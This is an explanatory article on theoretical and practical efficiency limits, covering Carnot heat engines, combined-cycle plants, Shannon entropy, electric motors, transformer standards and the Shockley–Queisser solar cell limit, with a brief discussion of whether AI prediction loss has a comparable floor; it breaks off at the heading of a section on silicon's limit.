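# Technologies that reached theoretical efficiency limits, and whether AI has such limits

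## How physics and information theory set limits on efficiency

Efficiency is useful output divided by input of the same kind, such as the mechanical work a motor delivers divided by the electrical energy it draws. Better materials and design usually raise it, but for some technologies physics or mathematics sets a theoretical limit, the best value any design can reach under stated assumptions. Electric motors, power transformers, silicon solar cells and communication links have all come close to their limits, and people have proposed comparable limits for artificial intelligence (AI).

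The simplest limit comes from the conservation of energy. A converter cannot put out more energy than it takes in, so its efficiency cannot exceed 100 percent. Apparent exceptions leave out some of the input. A heat pump can deliver three units of heat for one unit of electricity because it draws the other two from the outdoor air, and counting those as input brings the ratio back to 100 percent. This limit is as well established as anything in physics, but it is often a poor guide to how well a device uses its fuel. A household boiler turns nearly all of its fuel's energy into heat, yet its efficiency is only about 15 percent when measured against the work the same fuel could have done, according to Paoli and Cullen (2019), in *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*. They still use the higher figure because the boiler's purpose is to provide heat.

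Other limits, such as Carnot's limit on heat engines and the limit on solar cells, are derived from a set of assumptions. A device that doesn't meet those assumptions can exceed the limit without breaking any law of nature.

Randomness is the remaining source of limits, and it would impose them even on perfect machinery. Nobody can predict every toss of a fair coin, and noise on a communication line limits how fast it can carry data reliably.

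### Carnot's limit on heat engines

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published a short book on steam engines, *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*. The engines of the day turned less than 5 percent of their heat into work (Kostic, 2025, *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Réflexions'*). Carnot asked whether improvements had "an assignable limit" or could go on indefinitely, and whether some substance other than steam would work better.

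Carnot began by observing that heat does work only as it flows from a hot body to a cold one. A steam engine's furnace is useless without something cold to condense the steam. Any heat that flows from hot to cold without pushing a piston wastes a chance to do work, so Carnot designed an imaginary engine in which this never happens. A gas expands while touching the hot body and draws heat from it. The gas is then insulated and keeps expanding until it cools to the temperature of the cold body. Next, the piston compresses the gas against the cold body, which absorbs heat. Finally, the piston compresses the gas under insulation until it is hot again. Heat flows only between things at almost exactly the same temperature. If there is also no friction, the cycle can run backwards, using work to carry heat from cold to hot.

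Because a reversible engine can run backwards, no engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. Suppose a reversible engine has an efficiency of 30 percent and an inventor offers one with 40 percent. The inventor's engine takes 100 units of heat from the hot body, does 40 units of work and passes 60 units of heat to the cold body. If that work drives the reversible engine backwards, the reversible engine takes about 93 units of heat from the cold body and delivers about 133 to the hot one. Together, the two engines move about 33 units of heat from cold to hot with no outside work, which never happens. The same argument applies to any two reversible engines, so all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, whether they use steam, air or alcohol vapor.

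Carnot's original argument was that a better engine would create motive power out of nothing, but he believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, caloric. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s disproved the caloric theory. According to Fowler's *The Laws of Thermodynamics and Limits on Engine Efficiency*, Rudolf Clausius was the first to make clear that Carnot's analysis was almost right apart from his assumption about heat.

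Nor is the famous formula Carnot's own. He showed that the limit depends only on the two temperatures, and Kelvin and Clausius worked out how in the 1850s, as Kostic stresses. Kelvin's contribution, which *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) sets out, was to let the ideal engine define the temperature scale: the heat it takes in and the heat it gives off stand in the same ratio as the two absolute temperatures. Write Qh and Qc for those amounts of heat, and Th and Tc for the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies. Work is the difference between the two heats, so

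maximum efficiency = (Qh − Qc) / Qh = 1 − Tc/Th.

The temperatures must be in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Carnot's example used bodies at 100 °C and 0 °C, which gives a limit of 1 − 273/373, or 27 percent. Heating the hot body to 600 °C raises the limit to 69 percent. *Continuity and boundary conditions in thermodynamics* (2014) points out that reaching 100 percent would require a cold side at absolute zero or an infinitely hot source.

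An engine running exactly at Carnot's limit would deliver no power, because it would have to exchange heat across a vanishingly small temperature difference, which would take infinitely long. Real engines give up some efficiency for speed. Carnot's formula applies only to machines that take in their energy as heat. A fuel cell turns chemical energy directly into electricity, so its maximum efficiency is calculated differently.

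### Theoretical limits and practical ones

The most efficient heat engines now running are combined-cycle power plants, in which a gas turbine burns natural gas and a steam turbine runs on the hot exhaust. Keadby 2 in Lincolnshire, England, holds the Guinness World Records title *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*, at 64.18 percent, a figure verified in May 2024. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported that a Turkish plant that began commercial operation in May 2026 should exceed 63 percent.

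In the hottest class of turbine listed in *Combined Cycle Technology Trends* (Gülen, 2019), gas enters at about 1,600 °C. With surroundings at 15 °C, Carnot's formula gives a limit of 1 − 288/1873, or 85 percent, which seems to leave room to improve by 20 percentage points.

Most of the gap between real turbines and the Carnot limit cannot be closed. Carnot's formula assumes that all the heat arrives at the top temperature, but a turbine heats its air gradually, from the temperature at which it leaves the compressor up to the peak. Gülen, an engineer at the construction company Bechtel, argued in Turbomachinery Magazine's *Modern Gas Turbine Combined Cycle* (2013) that the simple comparison makes turbine designers look worse than they deserve. A fairer comparison uses the average temperature at which heat enters. For a future turbine at 1,700 °C, his figures in Turbomachinery Magazine's *A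 New Benchmark* imply an ideal efficiency of about 76 percent, the same as a Carnot engine with its hot side at only about 950 °C. Carnot's theorem holds in both calculations, but the second one better reflects how a turbine takes in heat.

Engineering can close only part of the gap between a machine and its ideal. Gülen analyzes a gas turbine without a steam stage that has an efficiency of 41.4 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for the ideal cycle. Removing every imperfection in the blades, seals, cooling and compressor would raise its efficiency to 53.4 percent. Burning the fuel accounts for the remaining five points, because combustion is irreversible even in a perfectly built combustor.

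Paoli and Cullen call this middle figure the technical limit. It allows for unavoidable friction and imperfect cycles but ignores cost. The theoretical limit is highest, followed by the technical limit, the best product on the market and the average device in use. For most of the technologies they studied, bringing the average device up to the best available would help more than research to improve the best. Power plants show a similar gap. The top American combined-cycle plants ran at 56 to 57 percent efficiency in the decade to 2015, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. That is well below their rated efficiency, because real plants start, stop, age and run at part load.

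A theoretical efficiency limit correctly derived from Carnot's premises cannot be exceeded. Practical limits are much less firm because they depend on what alloys can survive or what buyers will pay, and forecasts of them can be too low or too high. In 2015, Gülen judged in *How realistic are combined cycle efficiency targets?* that about 63 percent was the upper limit on combined cycle efficiency for the next 15 to 20 years. The Keadby 2 plant passed that nine years later. When a French plant set a record of 62.22 percent in 2016, the head of GE's gas power business told Modern Power Systems to expect 65 percent by the beginning of the next decade, but the record is still below that.

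### Measuring the gap that remains

Efficiency percentages become misleading near a limit, because a small gain can remove much of the remaining waste. A converter that improves from 98 to 99 percent efficiency halves its waste heat, from 2 percent of the input energy to 1 percent. An improvement from 50 to 51 percent reduces waste heat by only a fiftieth.

Raising a device's efficiency from 98 to 99 percent lowers the electricity bill by only about 1 percent, but it halves the energy wasted. The halving is the more useful measure for anyone who has to cool the device or wants to know how much of the remaining problem the engineers have solved. Similarly, a system that improves from 98 to 99 percent correct on a test makes half as many mistakes.

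When the theoretical limit on efficiency is below 100 percent, the room for improvement is the gap between current efficiency and that limit. If the limit is 76 percent, a power plant running at 64 percent can gain about 12 percentage points, not 36.

### Limits set by randomness

In his physics lectures, as quoted on AZ Quotes, Richard Feynman named two cases in which engineering had contributed to fundamental theory, Carnot's analysis of engines and Claude Shannon's information theory, and said they were closely related. Shannon, an American mathematician, published his theory in 1948. It gives a precise meaning to the idea that some things can be predicted only up to a certain limit.

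Start with surprise. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of it, so a certainty carries none and a rare event carries a lot. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(p) = Σ p log₂(1/p),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Each side of a fair coin has probability one half and carries 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit per toss. Now bend the coin so that it lands heads 90 percent of the time. Heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, and the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. This is a limit in the full sense. A long record of tosses of the bent coin compresses to about 0.47 bits per toss, and no lossless code, however clever, does better on average.

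All of that assumes the predictor knows how the coin is bent. Someone who believes in different probabilities, q, feels a surprise of log₂(1/q) at each outcome, while the outcomes still arrive at their true rates p. The average is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = Σ p log₂(1/q).

For the bent coin it works out as follows.

| Believed chance of heads | Cross-entropy (bits per toss) | Excess over entropy |
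|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 90% (correct) | 0.47 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The excess is the price of wrong beliefs, and overconfidence costs as surely as ignorance does. To see where it comes from, split the surprise in two: log₂(1/q) = log₂(1/p) + log₂(p/q). Averaging both sides over the true probabilities gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + Σ p log₂(p/q).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, named after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the beliefs match the true probabilities. (This follows because the natural logarithm ln x never exceeds x − 1, so the average of ln(q/p) is at most Σq − Σp, which is zero.) Learning can reduce the divergence to zero, but it cannot reduce the entropy.

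A forecaster who has to name one side also faces a limit. The best policy for the bent coin is to say heads every time, which is wrong on 10 percent of tosses. That figure is the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible predictor given the information it has. A coin obeys ordinary mechanics, so a predictor with high-speed video of the thumb could in principle call many of the tosses that look random to everyone else. Entropy and Bayes error depend on what the predictor knows as well as on the coin, so a statistical limit can change when new information arrives.

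Language models, the programs behind today's AI systems, learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their prediction loss is a cross-entropy, the average surprise per token of real text. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how this loss falls as a model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training data or more computing power. Many scaling laws consist of a constant, which researchers call the irreducible loss, plus terms that shrink toward zero.

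If that constant is the entropy of text, it sets a minimum on a text predictor's prediction loss, but it may not limit what the predictor can do. Similarly, the limit on a power plant's efficiency doesn't determine how many plants a country can build. Computation also has a proposed minimum energy, Landauer's limit, which is derived from thermodynamics, as Carnot's limit is. It remains unclear which of these kinds of limit, if any, applies to AI, and whether it applies to anything people want from AI.

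## Electric motors and power transformers in the last few percent

Conservation of energy limits the efficiency of electric motors and transformers to 100 percent, and no known law sets a lower limit. Carnot's limit does not apply, because neither takes in its energy as heat. The best large motors turn more than 99 percent of their electricity into motion, and many of the transformers on utility poles pass on more than 99 percent of theirs. How much of the remaining loss engineers remove depends on materials and on what buyers will pay for.

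### Where a motor loses energy

Most industrial motors are induction motors. The stator, the fixed outer part, has copper windings set in a stack of steel sheets. Alternating current in the windings produces a rotating magnetic field. The field drives currents through a cage of metal bars in the rotor, the part that turns. It also pushes on those currents, turning the shaft.

The first energy loss is in the stator winding, where electrical resistance produces heat at the rate

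heat = I²R,

where I is the current and R is the resistance. Doubling the current quadruples the heat. Doubling the cross-section of the wire halves the resistance, and so halves the heat.

The steel heats up in two ways. Reversing its magnetization takes a little energy each time, which ends up as heat. Engineers call this hysteresis loss, and it grows in proportion to the frequency of the current. The changing field also drives loops of current, called eddy currents, through the steel itself. They heat each kilogram at a rate proportional to

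(frequency × field strength × sheet thickness)² / resistivity.

Makers build the core from thin insulated sheets instead of a solid block to reduce eddy-current loss. Halving the sheets' thickness cuts this loss to a quarter.

The rotor bars also have resistance, so an induction motor always loses some power heating them. The rotor has to turn slightly slower than the field, because otherwise the field would not move past the bars and no current would flow in them. If the rotor turns 2 percent slower than the field, 2 percent of the power that reaches it becomes heat. Synchronous motors avoid most of this loss because their rotors turn at the same speed as the field.

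Friction in the bearings and air drag on the rotor and cooling fan take some of the mechanical power. Engineers group the remaining losses as stray losses, which come largely from magnetic fields that leak into places such as the frame.

Large machines waste a smaller share of their energy. Suppose an engineer doubles every dimension of a motor but keeps its speed, the field strength in the steel and the current per square millimeter of copper the same. The motor now contains eight times as much copper and steel, which give off eight times as much heat. But the windings carry four times the current, and the core carries four times the magnetic flux, which allows four times the voltage. The power therefore rises sixteenfold, and the share of energy lost falls by half. By this rough rule, the share lost shrinks as the fourth root of the motor's power. (Cooling gets harder, though, because the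 surface has only quadrupled.)

### Motor efficiency since 1945

*A Performance Evaluation of Three-Phase Induction Electric Motors between 1945 and 2020* (de Souza, Salotti and colleagues, 2022) covers 359 new induction motors of three sizes and four speeds, selected from about 21,000 test reports at the University of São Paulo's electrical machines laboratory. The fastest type, with two magnetic poles, improved as follows.

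| Rated output | Average efficiency, 1945 | Average efficiency, 2020 | Cut in energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 kW | 79.1% | 90.2% | 53% |
| 37 kW | 81.5% | 94.5% | 70% |
| 150 kW | 89.1% | 96.2% | 65% |

The cuts ranged from 45 to 73 percent across all four speeds. The fourth-root rule fits the 2020 column well. The smallest motors lost 9.8 percent, from which the rule predicts losses of 5.5 percent for the middle size and 3.9 percent for the largest. The measured losses are 5.5 and 3.8 percent.

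These measurements are independent, which makes them better than figures from manufacturers' catalogs, but they are sparse. Only 68 of the motors had two poles, or about one of each size every three years, and de Souza and colleagues filled the gaps by linear interpolation, so the long-run trend is more reliable than the figure for any single year.

Efficiency rose until the mid-1960s, then fell into the 1980s, in some cases to below its 1945 level, before rising again. Historical figures from the engineering company ABB and the US government show a similar fall, but those from another maker, WEG, do not.

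The cause was better insulation. New varnishes withstood much higher temperatures than the older cotton and silk, and they carried heat out of the windings better. Makers could use thinner copper wire, let it run hot and sell a smaller, cheaper motor. The thinner wire had more resistance, so customers paid less for the motor but more for electricity. De Souza and colleagues point out that energy was cheap at the time.

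The United States and Canada introduced minimum efficiency standards for motors in 1997, and other large economies followed. Manufacturers complied mainly by adding back copper, which made motors heavier again. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a global standards body, sorts motors into efficiency classes from IE1, the lowest, to IE4. The planned IE5 class is meant to have energy losses about 20 percent lower than IE4. The São Paulo motors of 2020 were IE3, so the averages in the table are below the best then available.

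De Souza and colleagues credit the standards with much of the recovery, and conclude that the market did not improve efficiency by itself when innovation was slow. Their data only partly support this, since efficiency began to recover in the 1980s, years before the first standards. Sven Sjöberg, whose history of ABB's motors they cite, attributed the company's gains up to 1996 to better materials and manufacturing, not regulation. The standards probably explain the later gains better than they explain the start of the recovery.

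### A motor at 99.13 percent

In 2025, ABB measured 99.13 percent efficiency in a 56-megawatt synchronous motor built for a steel plant in India, beating its own 2017 record of 99.05 percent. Energy loss fell from 0.95 to 0.87 percent of the input, a cut of about 8 percent, but the motor still gives off almost half a megawatt of heat at full power. The fourth-root rule, extrapolated from a 3.7 kW motor, predicts a loss of 0.88 percent. The close match is partly luck, because it compares average small induction motors with a record-breaking synchronous one, but it suggests that size accounts for much of the motor's efficiency.

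ABB's standard design for this job is 98.64 percent efficient. At full power, it would draw about 280 kilowatts more than the record motor, or about 61 gigawatt-hours over 25 years of nonstop running, which is the saving ABB reports. The company values that saving at $5.9 million and puts the payback time at just over three months. These figures all come from ABB and depend on the motor hardly ever stopping. They imply that the more efficient design cost only about $60,000 extra.

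Such a cheap improvement is surprising so close to the limit. If ABB's figures are right, many buyers of large motors have been passing up easy savings, possibly because the IE classes do not cover motors above 1 megawatt. In *What are the limits to motor efficiency?*, Porsby, who leads development of high-speed synchronous machines at ABB, puts the average for large synchronous motors at 98.2 to 98.8 percent. Porsby attributes the record to precise manufacturing and careful optimization of proven technology, with no exotic materials. Another 8 percent cut in losses would bring efficiency to about 99.2 percent, and Porsby expects it to be far harder.

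### Core loss and load loss in a transformer

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current using two windings on a shared steel core. Current in one winding magnetizes the core, and the changing field drives a current in the other. A transformer has no moving parts, so there is no bearing friction, and nearly all the wasted energy is heat in the core and windings.

The core loss is roughly constant. The steel's magnetization keeps reversing for as long as the transformer is connected, even if nobody is drawing power. The load loss, mostly heat in the windings, grows with the square of the current. Write P₀ for the core loss, P₁ for the load loss at full load, and x for the actual load as a fraction of full load. The energy lost per unit delivered is then proportional to

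(P₀ + x²P₁) / x = P₀/x + xP₁.

At light load the first term dominates, because the core wastes as much as ever while the transformer delivers little. At heavy load the second term dominates. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −P₀/x² + P₁, equals zero, which gives

P₀ = x²P₁.

Efficiency therefore peaks at the load where core loss and load loss are equal.

A transformer rated at 50 kilovolt-amperes (kVA) can deliver 50 kilowatts to a simple load such as heaters. Suppose its core loss is 100 watts and its load loss at full load is 500 watts.

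| Load | Core loss | Load loss | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 W | 5 W | 97.94% |
| 20% | 100 W | 20 W | 98.81% |
| 45% | 100 W | 100 W | 99.11% |
| 100% | 100 W | 500 W | 98.81% |

Efficiency stays close to its peak between 45 and 50 percent load. At half load, this example just meets the US minimum of 99.11 percent. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2024) lists that minimum, which has applied to new transformers of this size since 2016.

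### Better steel for the core

Core loss in electrical machines fell from 8.16 watts per kilogram of steel in 1884 to 0.44 in 1970, a drop of about 95 percent, according to figures that de Souza and colleagues compiled. Charles Steinmetz of General Electric worked out how energy loss in iron depends on the magnetic field, which led makers to use thinner sheets. Around 1900, the English metallurgist Robert Hadfield added up to 3 percent silicon to iron, which raised its resistivity and so weakened eddy currents. In 1933, a team under the American metallurgist Norman Goss developed grain-oriented steel, whose crystals line up in one direction. This steel magnetizes easily along that direction, which suits a transformer because the field in its core always follows the same path. Motors mostly use unoriented steel because their field rotates.

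The next step was a metal without crystals. Makers of amorphous alloy cool the molten metal too fast for crystals to form, producing a ribbon thinner than ordinary electrical steel. According to the Department of Energy, amorphous cores cut core loss by roughly 50 to 70 percent compared with grain-oriented steel. In the example above, a 60 percent cut would lower core loss to 40 watts and raise efficiency at half load from 99.11 to 99.34 percent. But amorphous metal cannot carry as strong a magnetic field, so amorphous cores have tended to be bulkier.

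One consultant told the department that General Electric made more than 600,000 amorphous transformers between 1986 and 2001. More than 90 percent of oil-filled distribution transformers sold in Canada now have amorphous cores, but amorphous transformers lost ground in the United States after the early 1990s. Metglas, the only American producer of the metal, largely blames utilities that stopped comparing transformers by lifetime cost. Buyers chose a lower price over a better design, as motor buyers did in the 1960s.

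A transformer with a better core can still waste more energy at high load. The US standard for oil-filled transformers applies at half load, so a maker who saves energy in the core can spend less on the windings and still comply. With a 40-watt core, the 50 kVA transformer could meet the 99.15 percent that the US will require from 2029 even if its load loss at full load rose to almost 700 watts. Its efficiency at full load would then be 98.55 percent, compared with 98.81 percent for the older design. Makers of data center equipment, which often runs at 60 to 80 percent of full load, raised this objection. The department agreed that makers who design to the bare minimum often let load losses rise to save money, but answered that amorphous cores do not require this.

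### Why the US rule stopped short of the best designs

In April 2024, the Department of Energy tightened its standards for distribution transformers, which lower the voltage for homes and businesses. The law requires it to choose the greatest improvement that is both technologically feasible and economically justified. The department examined five efficiency levels for oil-filled transformers, the kind utilities buy, starting with the highest.

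| Level | Energy saved (quadrillion Btu) | Net benefit to buyers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (most efficient feasible) | 10.91 | −$7.39 billion | Rejected |
| 4 | 10.67 | $2.82 billion | Rejected |
| 3 | 2.73 | $0.56 billion | Adopted |

The figures cover 30 years of purchases, and the net benefit discounts future savings by 7 percent a year. Level 3 saves about 13 percent of the energy that these transformers would otherwise waste, while levels 4 and 5 would save about half of that energy.

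Level 5 cost too much. It would save only 2 percent more energy than level 4 but turn a gain of almost $3 billion for buyers into a loss of more than $7 billion. For one class of transformers, the payback time would be 42 years, longer than the average transformer lasts. Engineers call this the efficiency wall. At first, adding a little metal raises efficiency a little. But a larger core needs thicker conductors, which have higher stray and eddy losses, and making up for those losses takes still more metal. Designers who switch to a better material reach the wall again at a higher efficiency.

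Level 4 would have saved buyers money. The department rejected it because almost all transformers would have needed amorphous cores, when transformers were already scarce. American distribution transformers use about 225,000 metric tons of core steel a year, and the country can produce only about 45,000 tons of amorphous metal. The department thought the supply of amorphous metal could grow quickly, but it was more worried about the transformer makers. They would have had to spend an estimated $587 million, largely on new equipment, and retrain their workers while utilities were waiting up to two years for deliveries.

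The department had proposed a stricter rule in January 2023. It would have put amorphous cores in almost 90 percent of transformers within three years, according to Power Magazine's *DOE Eases Requirements in Final Transformer Efficiency Standards Amid Supply Chain Strain*. The final rule lets about 75 percent of transformers keep using grain-oriented steel and allows five years for compliance. The head of Metglas, which stood to gain from the stricter version, called the result "a missed opportunity."

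The new minimums apply to transformers made from April 23, 2029. Some of those for oil-filled units at half load are:

| Transformer | Minimum since 2016 | Minimum from 2029 | Approximate cut in energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-phase, 10 kVA | 98.70% | 98.77% | 5% |
| Single-phase, 50 kVA | 99.11% | 99.15% | 5% |
| Single-phase, 833 kVA | 99.55% | 99.64% | 20% |
| Three-phase, 300 kVA | 99.27% | 99.42% | 20% |
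| Three-phase, 500 kVA | 99.35% | 99.38% | 5% |

Because of the compromise over steel, the 300 kVA unit has to reach a higher efficiency than the 500 kVA one, even though larger transformers are naturally more efficient. The department expects makers to use amorphous cores for the smaller unit but leaves them free to use grain-oriented steel for the larger. Air-cooled transformers have separate minimum efficiencies, ranging from 97.46 to 99.52 percent.

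The rule may still change. In June 2026, after a presidential determination that transformers and core steel are essential to national defense, the Department of Energy (2026) asked for evidence on how the standards affect supply chains and domestic manufacturing. Utility Dive reported in late July that utilities and most manufacturers opposed repeal, although the main association of investor-owned utilities wanted more time to comply. Cleveland-Cliffs, the only North American producer of grain-oriented steel for these transformers, had welcomed the rule in 2024 but now wanted it revised, and suggested keeping the 2016 standards indefinitely. As of late July, the department had not changed the rule or its 2029 deadline.

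### Why the economic optimum lies below 100 percent

Buyers who consider lifetime cost choose the transformer that minimizes what the Department of Energy calls total owning cost:

total owning cost = price + A × core loss + B × load loss.

A and B are the present values, in dollars per watt, of the energy the transformer will waste over its life. One watt of core loss wastes 8.76 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs 88 cents if electricity is 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Over an average life of 32 years, with future costs discounted at 7 percent, A comes to about $11, so removing a watt of core loss is worth about $11 to the buyer. B is smaller because transformers rarely run at full load.

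The cheapest choice always leaves some energy loss. Lord Kelvin showed why in 1881, for electrical cables. Suppose that a winding contains m kilograms of copper at a price of c per kilogram. Its resistance falls as the wire gets thicker, so the lifetime cost of the wasted energy is K/m, where K depends on the current and the price of electricity. The total is

cm + K/m,

which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at m = √(K/c). Beyond that point, another kilogram of copper costs more than the energy it saves. If electricity became four times as expensive, the best winding would contain twice as much copper and waste half as much energy. The waste would reach zero only if copper were free or electricity infinitely expensive.

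ABB's *IE6 SynRM motors are engineered to outrun the demands of today*, which advertises a class of motor beyond IE5, puts electricity at about 97 percent of a motor's lifetime cost and the purchase price at about 2 percent. Most of that electricity does useful work. In a motor that is 96 percent efficient, the wasted part comes to about 4 percent of lifetime cost. That is twice the purchase price, so paying extra for efficiency can make sense, but the possible saving is far smaller than the total electricity bill, which sellers of efficient motors often stress.

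Running time also matters. ABB calculates that a 110 kW IE6 motor and drive pay back their extra cost over an IE4 package in about eight months, assuming the motor runs every hour of the year at an average of 75 percent power. At 2,000 hours a year, roughly a single daytime shift, payback would take almost three years. The economic optimum therefore differs between factories, even for identical motors.

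Many buyers choose less efficient equipment than would save them the most money. The Department of Energy lists several reasons, including poor information, too much weight on short-term costs, and split incentives, as when a builder chooses the equipment and someone else pays for the electricity.

Superconductors may avoid the tradeoff because they carry direct current without resistance. Rahman (2015), in *Key Enabling Technologies for Next Generation Electric Machines (NGEM)*, judged that motor makers had already made the largest gains available from existing materials. Superconducting windings could eliminate resistance loss in the rotor and allow stronger magnetic fields. Rahman estimated that superconducting machines in industry could save 0.19 percent of US electricity.

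Superconductors would not eliminate friction, air drag or any losses in the steel, and they give off some heat when they carry alternating current. They also need refrigeration, which is subject to Carnot's limit. Removing one watt of heat at 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, and releasing it at room temperature (300 kelvin) takes at least (300 − 77)/77, or 2.9 watts, and real refrigerators need several times more. A superconducting machine could move the economic optimum closer to 100 percent if the wire and the cooling became cheap enough, but it could not raise the limit. Even a lossless replacement for a motor like ABB's record holder would save less than 1 percent of the electricity.

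## Solar cells and the Shockley–Queisser limit

A solar cell with a single light-absorbing material can convert at most 33.7 percent of the energy in sunlight into electricity. The physicists William Shockley and Hans Queisser first calculated this limit in 1961, and the 33.7 percent figure comes from repeating their calculation with modern data on sunlight. The limit for silicon, the material in most solar panels, is lower, at about 29.4 percent, and the best silicon cells have reached 28.29 percent. Cells that add a second light-absorbing material to the silicon are not subject to these limits and have exceeded both.

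Before 1961, physicists estimated the limit on solar cell efficiency from the measured properties of existing cells. Shockley and Queisser (1961), in *Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells*, objected that no physical law prevented better cells from exceeding such an estimate. They compared this to studying steam power without the second law of thermodynamics, when engineers could have calculated the efficiency of any given plant but not how much more efficient a plant could become. Their limit was up to 50 percent higher than the accepted one, which may therefore have been as low as 20 percent. Silicon cells passed 20 percent long ago. Markvart (2019), in *Ideal Solar Cell Efficiencies*, reports that Shockley and Queisser had trouble publishing the result.

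### Photons and the band gap

Light comes in packets called photons. A blue photon carries about 2.8 electronvolts (eV) of energy and a red one about 1.8. One eV is the energy an electron gains from a 1-volt battery. A solar cell is made of a semiconductor, a material whose electrons cannot have energies within a certain range, called the band gap. A photon with enough energy lifts an electron across the gap and leaves behind a hole, a vacancy that acts like a positive charge. The electron and the hole leave the cell through different contacts, which drives a current around the circuit.

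The band gap causes two large energy losses. Photons with less energy than the gap pass through the cell. Photons with more energy each create one electron–hole pair, but the pair loses the excess as heat within trillionths of a second. In silicon, which has a gap of about 1.1 eV, a blue photon yields no more electrical energy than an infrared photon with less than half its energy.

A narrow gap therefore absorbs more photons but keeps less energy from each. The energy left after both losses is the number of photons above the gap multiplied by the gap. Standard test sunlight delivers 100 milliwatts to each square centimeter, and silicon can absorb enough of its photons to drive a current of 44.3 milliamperes. Multiplying that current by silicon's gap, expressed as 1.10 volts, gives 48.7 milliwatts, or about 49 percent of the incoming energy. Shockley and Queisser calculated a maximum of 44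 percent at this stage because they treated the sun as a simple glowing body at 6,000 kelvin.

### Why a solar cell has to emit light

The remaining loss is less obvious, and Shockley and Queisser's main contribution was finding its minimum. Anything that absorbs light must also emit it. A silicon cell in a dark room, at the same temperature as the walls, absorbs a few of the infrared photons the walls emit. Because nothing in the room is changing, the cell must emit photons at the same rate, which it does when electrons fall back into holes. Physicists call this principle detailed balance. At 300 kelvin, the rate is only about 1,700 photons per second from each square centimeter.

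Sunlight fills the cell with extra electrons and holes, which raises the voltage, and they meet more often. The rate of emission grows exponentially with the voltage V, so the current that reaches the circuit is

current = Js − J₀ (exp(V/0.0259) − 1).

Here Js is the current sunlight would drive if every pair reached the contacts, J₀ is the faint emission in the dark expressed as a current, and 0.0259 volts is the thermal voltage at 300 kelvin. Each extra 0.06 volts multiplies the emission by ten.

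The highest possible voltage is the one at which the cell emits photons as fast as it absorbs them. Setting the current to zero gives

highest voltage = 0.0259 × ln(Js/J₀ + 1).

In a silicon solar cell, sunlight creates electron-hole pairs about 160 trillion times as fast as thermal radiation from room-temperature surroundings does. The cell's maximum voltage is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 32.7, multiplied by the thermal voltage, which is about 0.026 volts at room temperature. The result is about 0.85 volts, well below the 1.1 volts that correspond to silicon's band gap.

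A solar cell delivers no power at its highest voltage because no current flows. A slightly lower voltage greatly reduces the light the cell emits and lets most of the current flow. At the best voltage, the cell's power is about 87 percent of its highest current times its highest voltage, a share that engineers call the fill factor. *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed* (Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues, 2019) gives the ideal values for several band gaps.

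| Band gap | Highest current (mA/cm²) | Energy left after the two band-gap losses | Highest voltage | Fill factor | Maximum efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 eV (silicon) | 44.3 | 48.7% | 0.858 V | 86.8% | 33.0% |
| 1.42 eV (gallium arsenide) | 32.1 | 45.6% | 1.157 V | 89.5% | 33.2% |
| 1.77 eV (a quantum-dot material) | 20.5 | 36.3% | 1.484 V | 91.3% | 27.8% |

The maximum efficiency is the product of the current, the voltage and the fill factor. It peaks at 33.7 percent for a band gap of 1.34 eV, according to *Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films* (2024). Shockley and Queisser originally calculated 30 percent at 1.1 eV. The curve of efficiency against band gap is quite flat, so the exact gap is not very important. *Theoretical Limits of Photovoltaics Efficiency and Possible Improvements by Intuitive Approaches* (2014) puts the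 limit at about 30 percent or more for any gap between 0.91 and 1.57 eV.

At the best gap, the energy in sunlight divides roughly as follows.

| Where the energy goes | Share of sunlight |
|---|---|
| Photons below the gap pass through | 30% |
| Energy above the gap becomes heat | 23% |
| Emission of light and reduced voltage | 13% |
| Electricity | 34% |

Physicists have disagreed about what explains the 13 percent. Guillemoles and colleagues attributed much of it to the work of moving charges to the contacts. Markvart replied that most of it is optical. Sunlight arrives from a small disk in the sky, but the cell emits in every direction, a mismatch of a factor of about 46,000. This lowers the cell's voltage by 0.0259 × ln(46,000), or 0.28 volts, which amounts to nearly 10 percent of the energy in sunlight. The distinction matters because engineers can reduce an optical loss with lenses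 or mirrors.

### What the limit assumes

Some of Shockley and Queisser's assumptions are ideals that real cells can only approach. Their cell absorbs every photon with energy above the band gap, its contacts have no resistance, and its electrons and holes recombine only by emitting light. Relaxing any of these assumptions lowers the efficiency. Four other assumptions describe a particular kind of cell, and a different kind can exceed the limit.

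| Assumption | A way around it |
|---|---|
| The cell has one band gap | Stack materials with different gaps |
| Each photon creates one electron–hole pair | Use a material that makes two pairs from one photon |
| Each pair cools fully before leaving the cell | Collect the charges while they are still hot |
| Sunlight is unconcentrated | Focus it with lenses or mirrors |

Shockley and Queisser knew about some of these possibilities. They cited experiments in which photons with about three times the band gap energy produced extra electron–hole pairs, but chose to leave the effect out. They also noted that, with reflectors, a solar converter could in principle approach the Carnot limit for a heat engine running between the temperatures of the sun and the cell.

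### Silicon's lower limit

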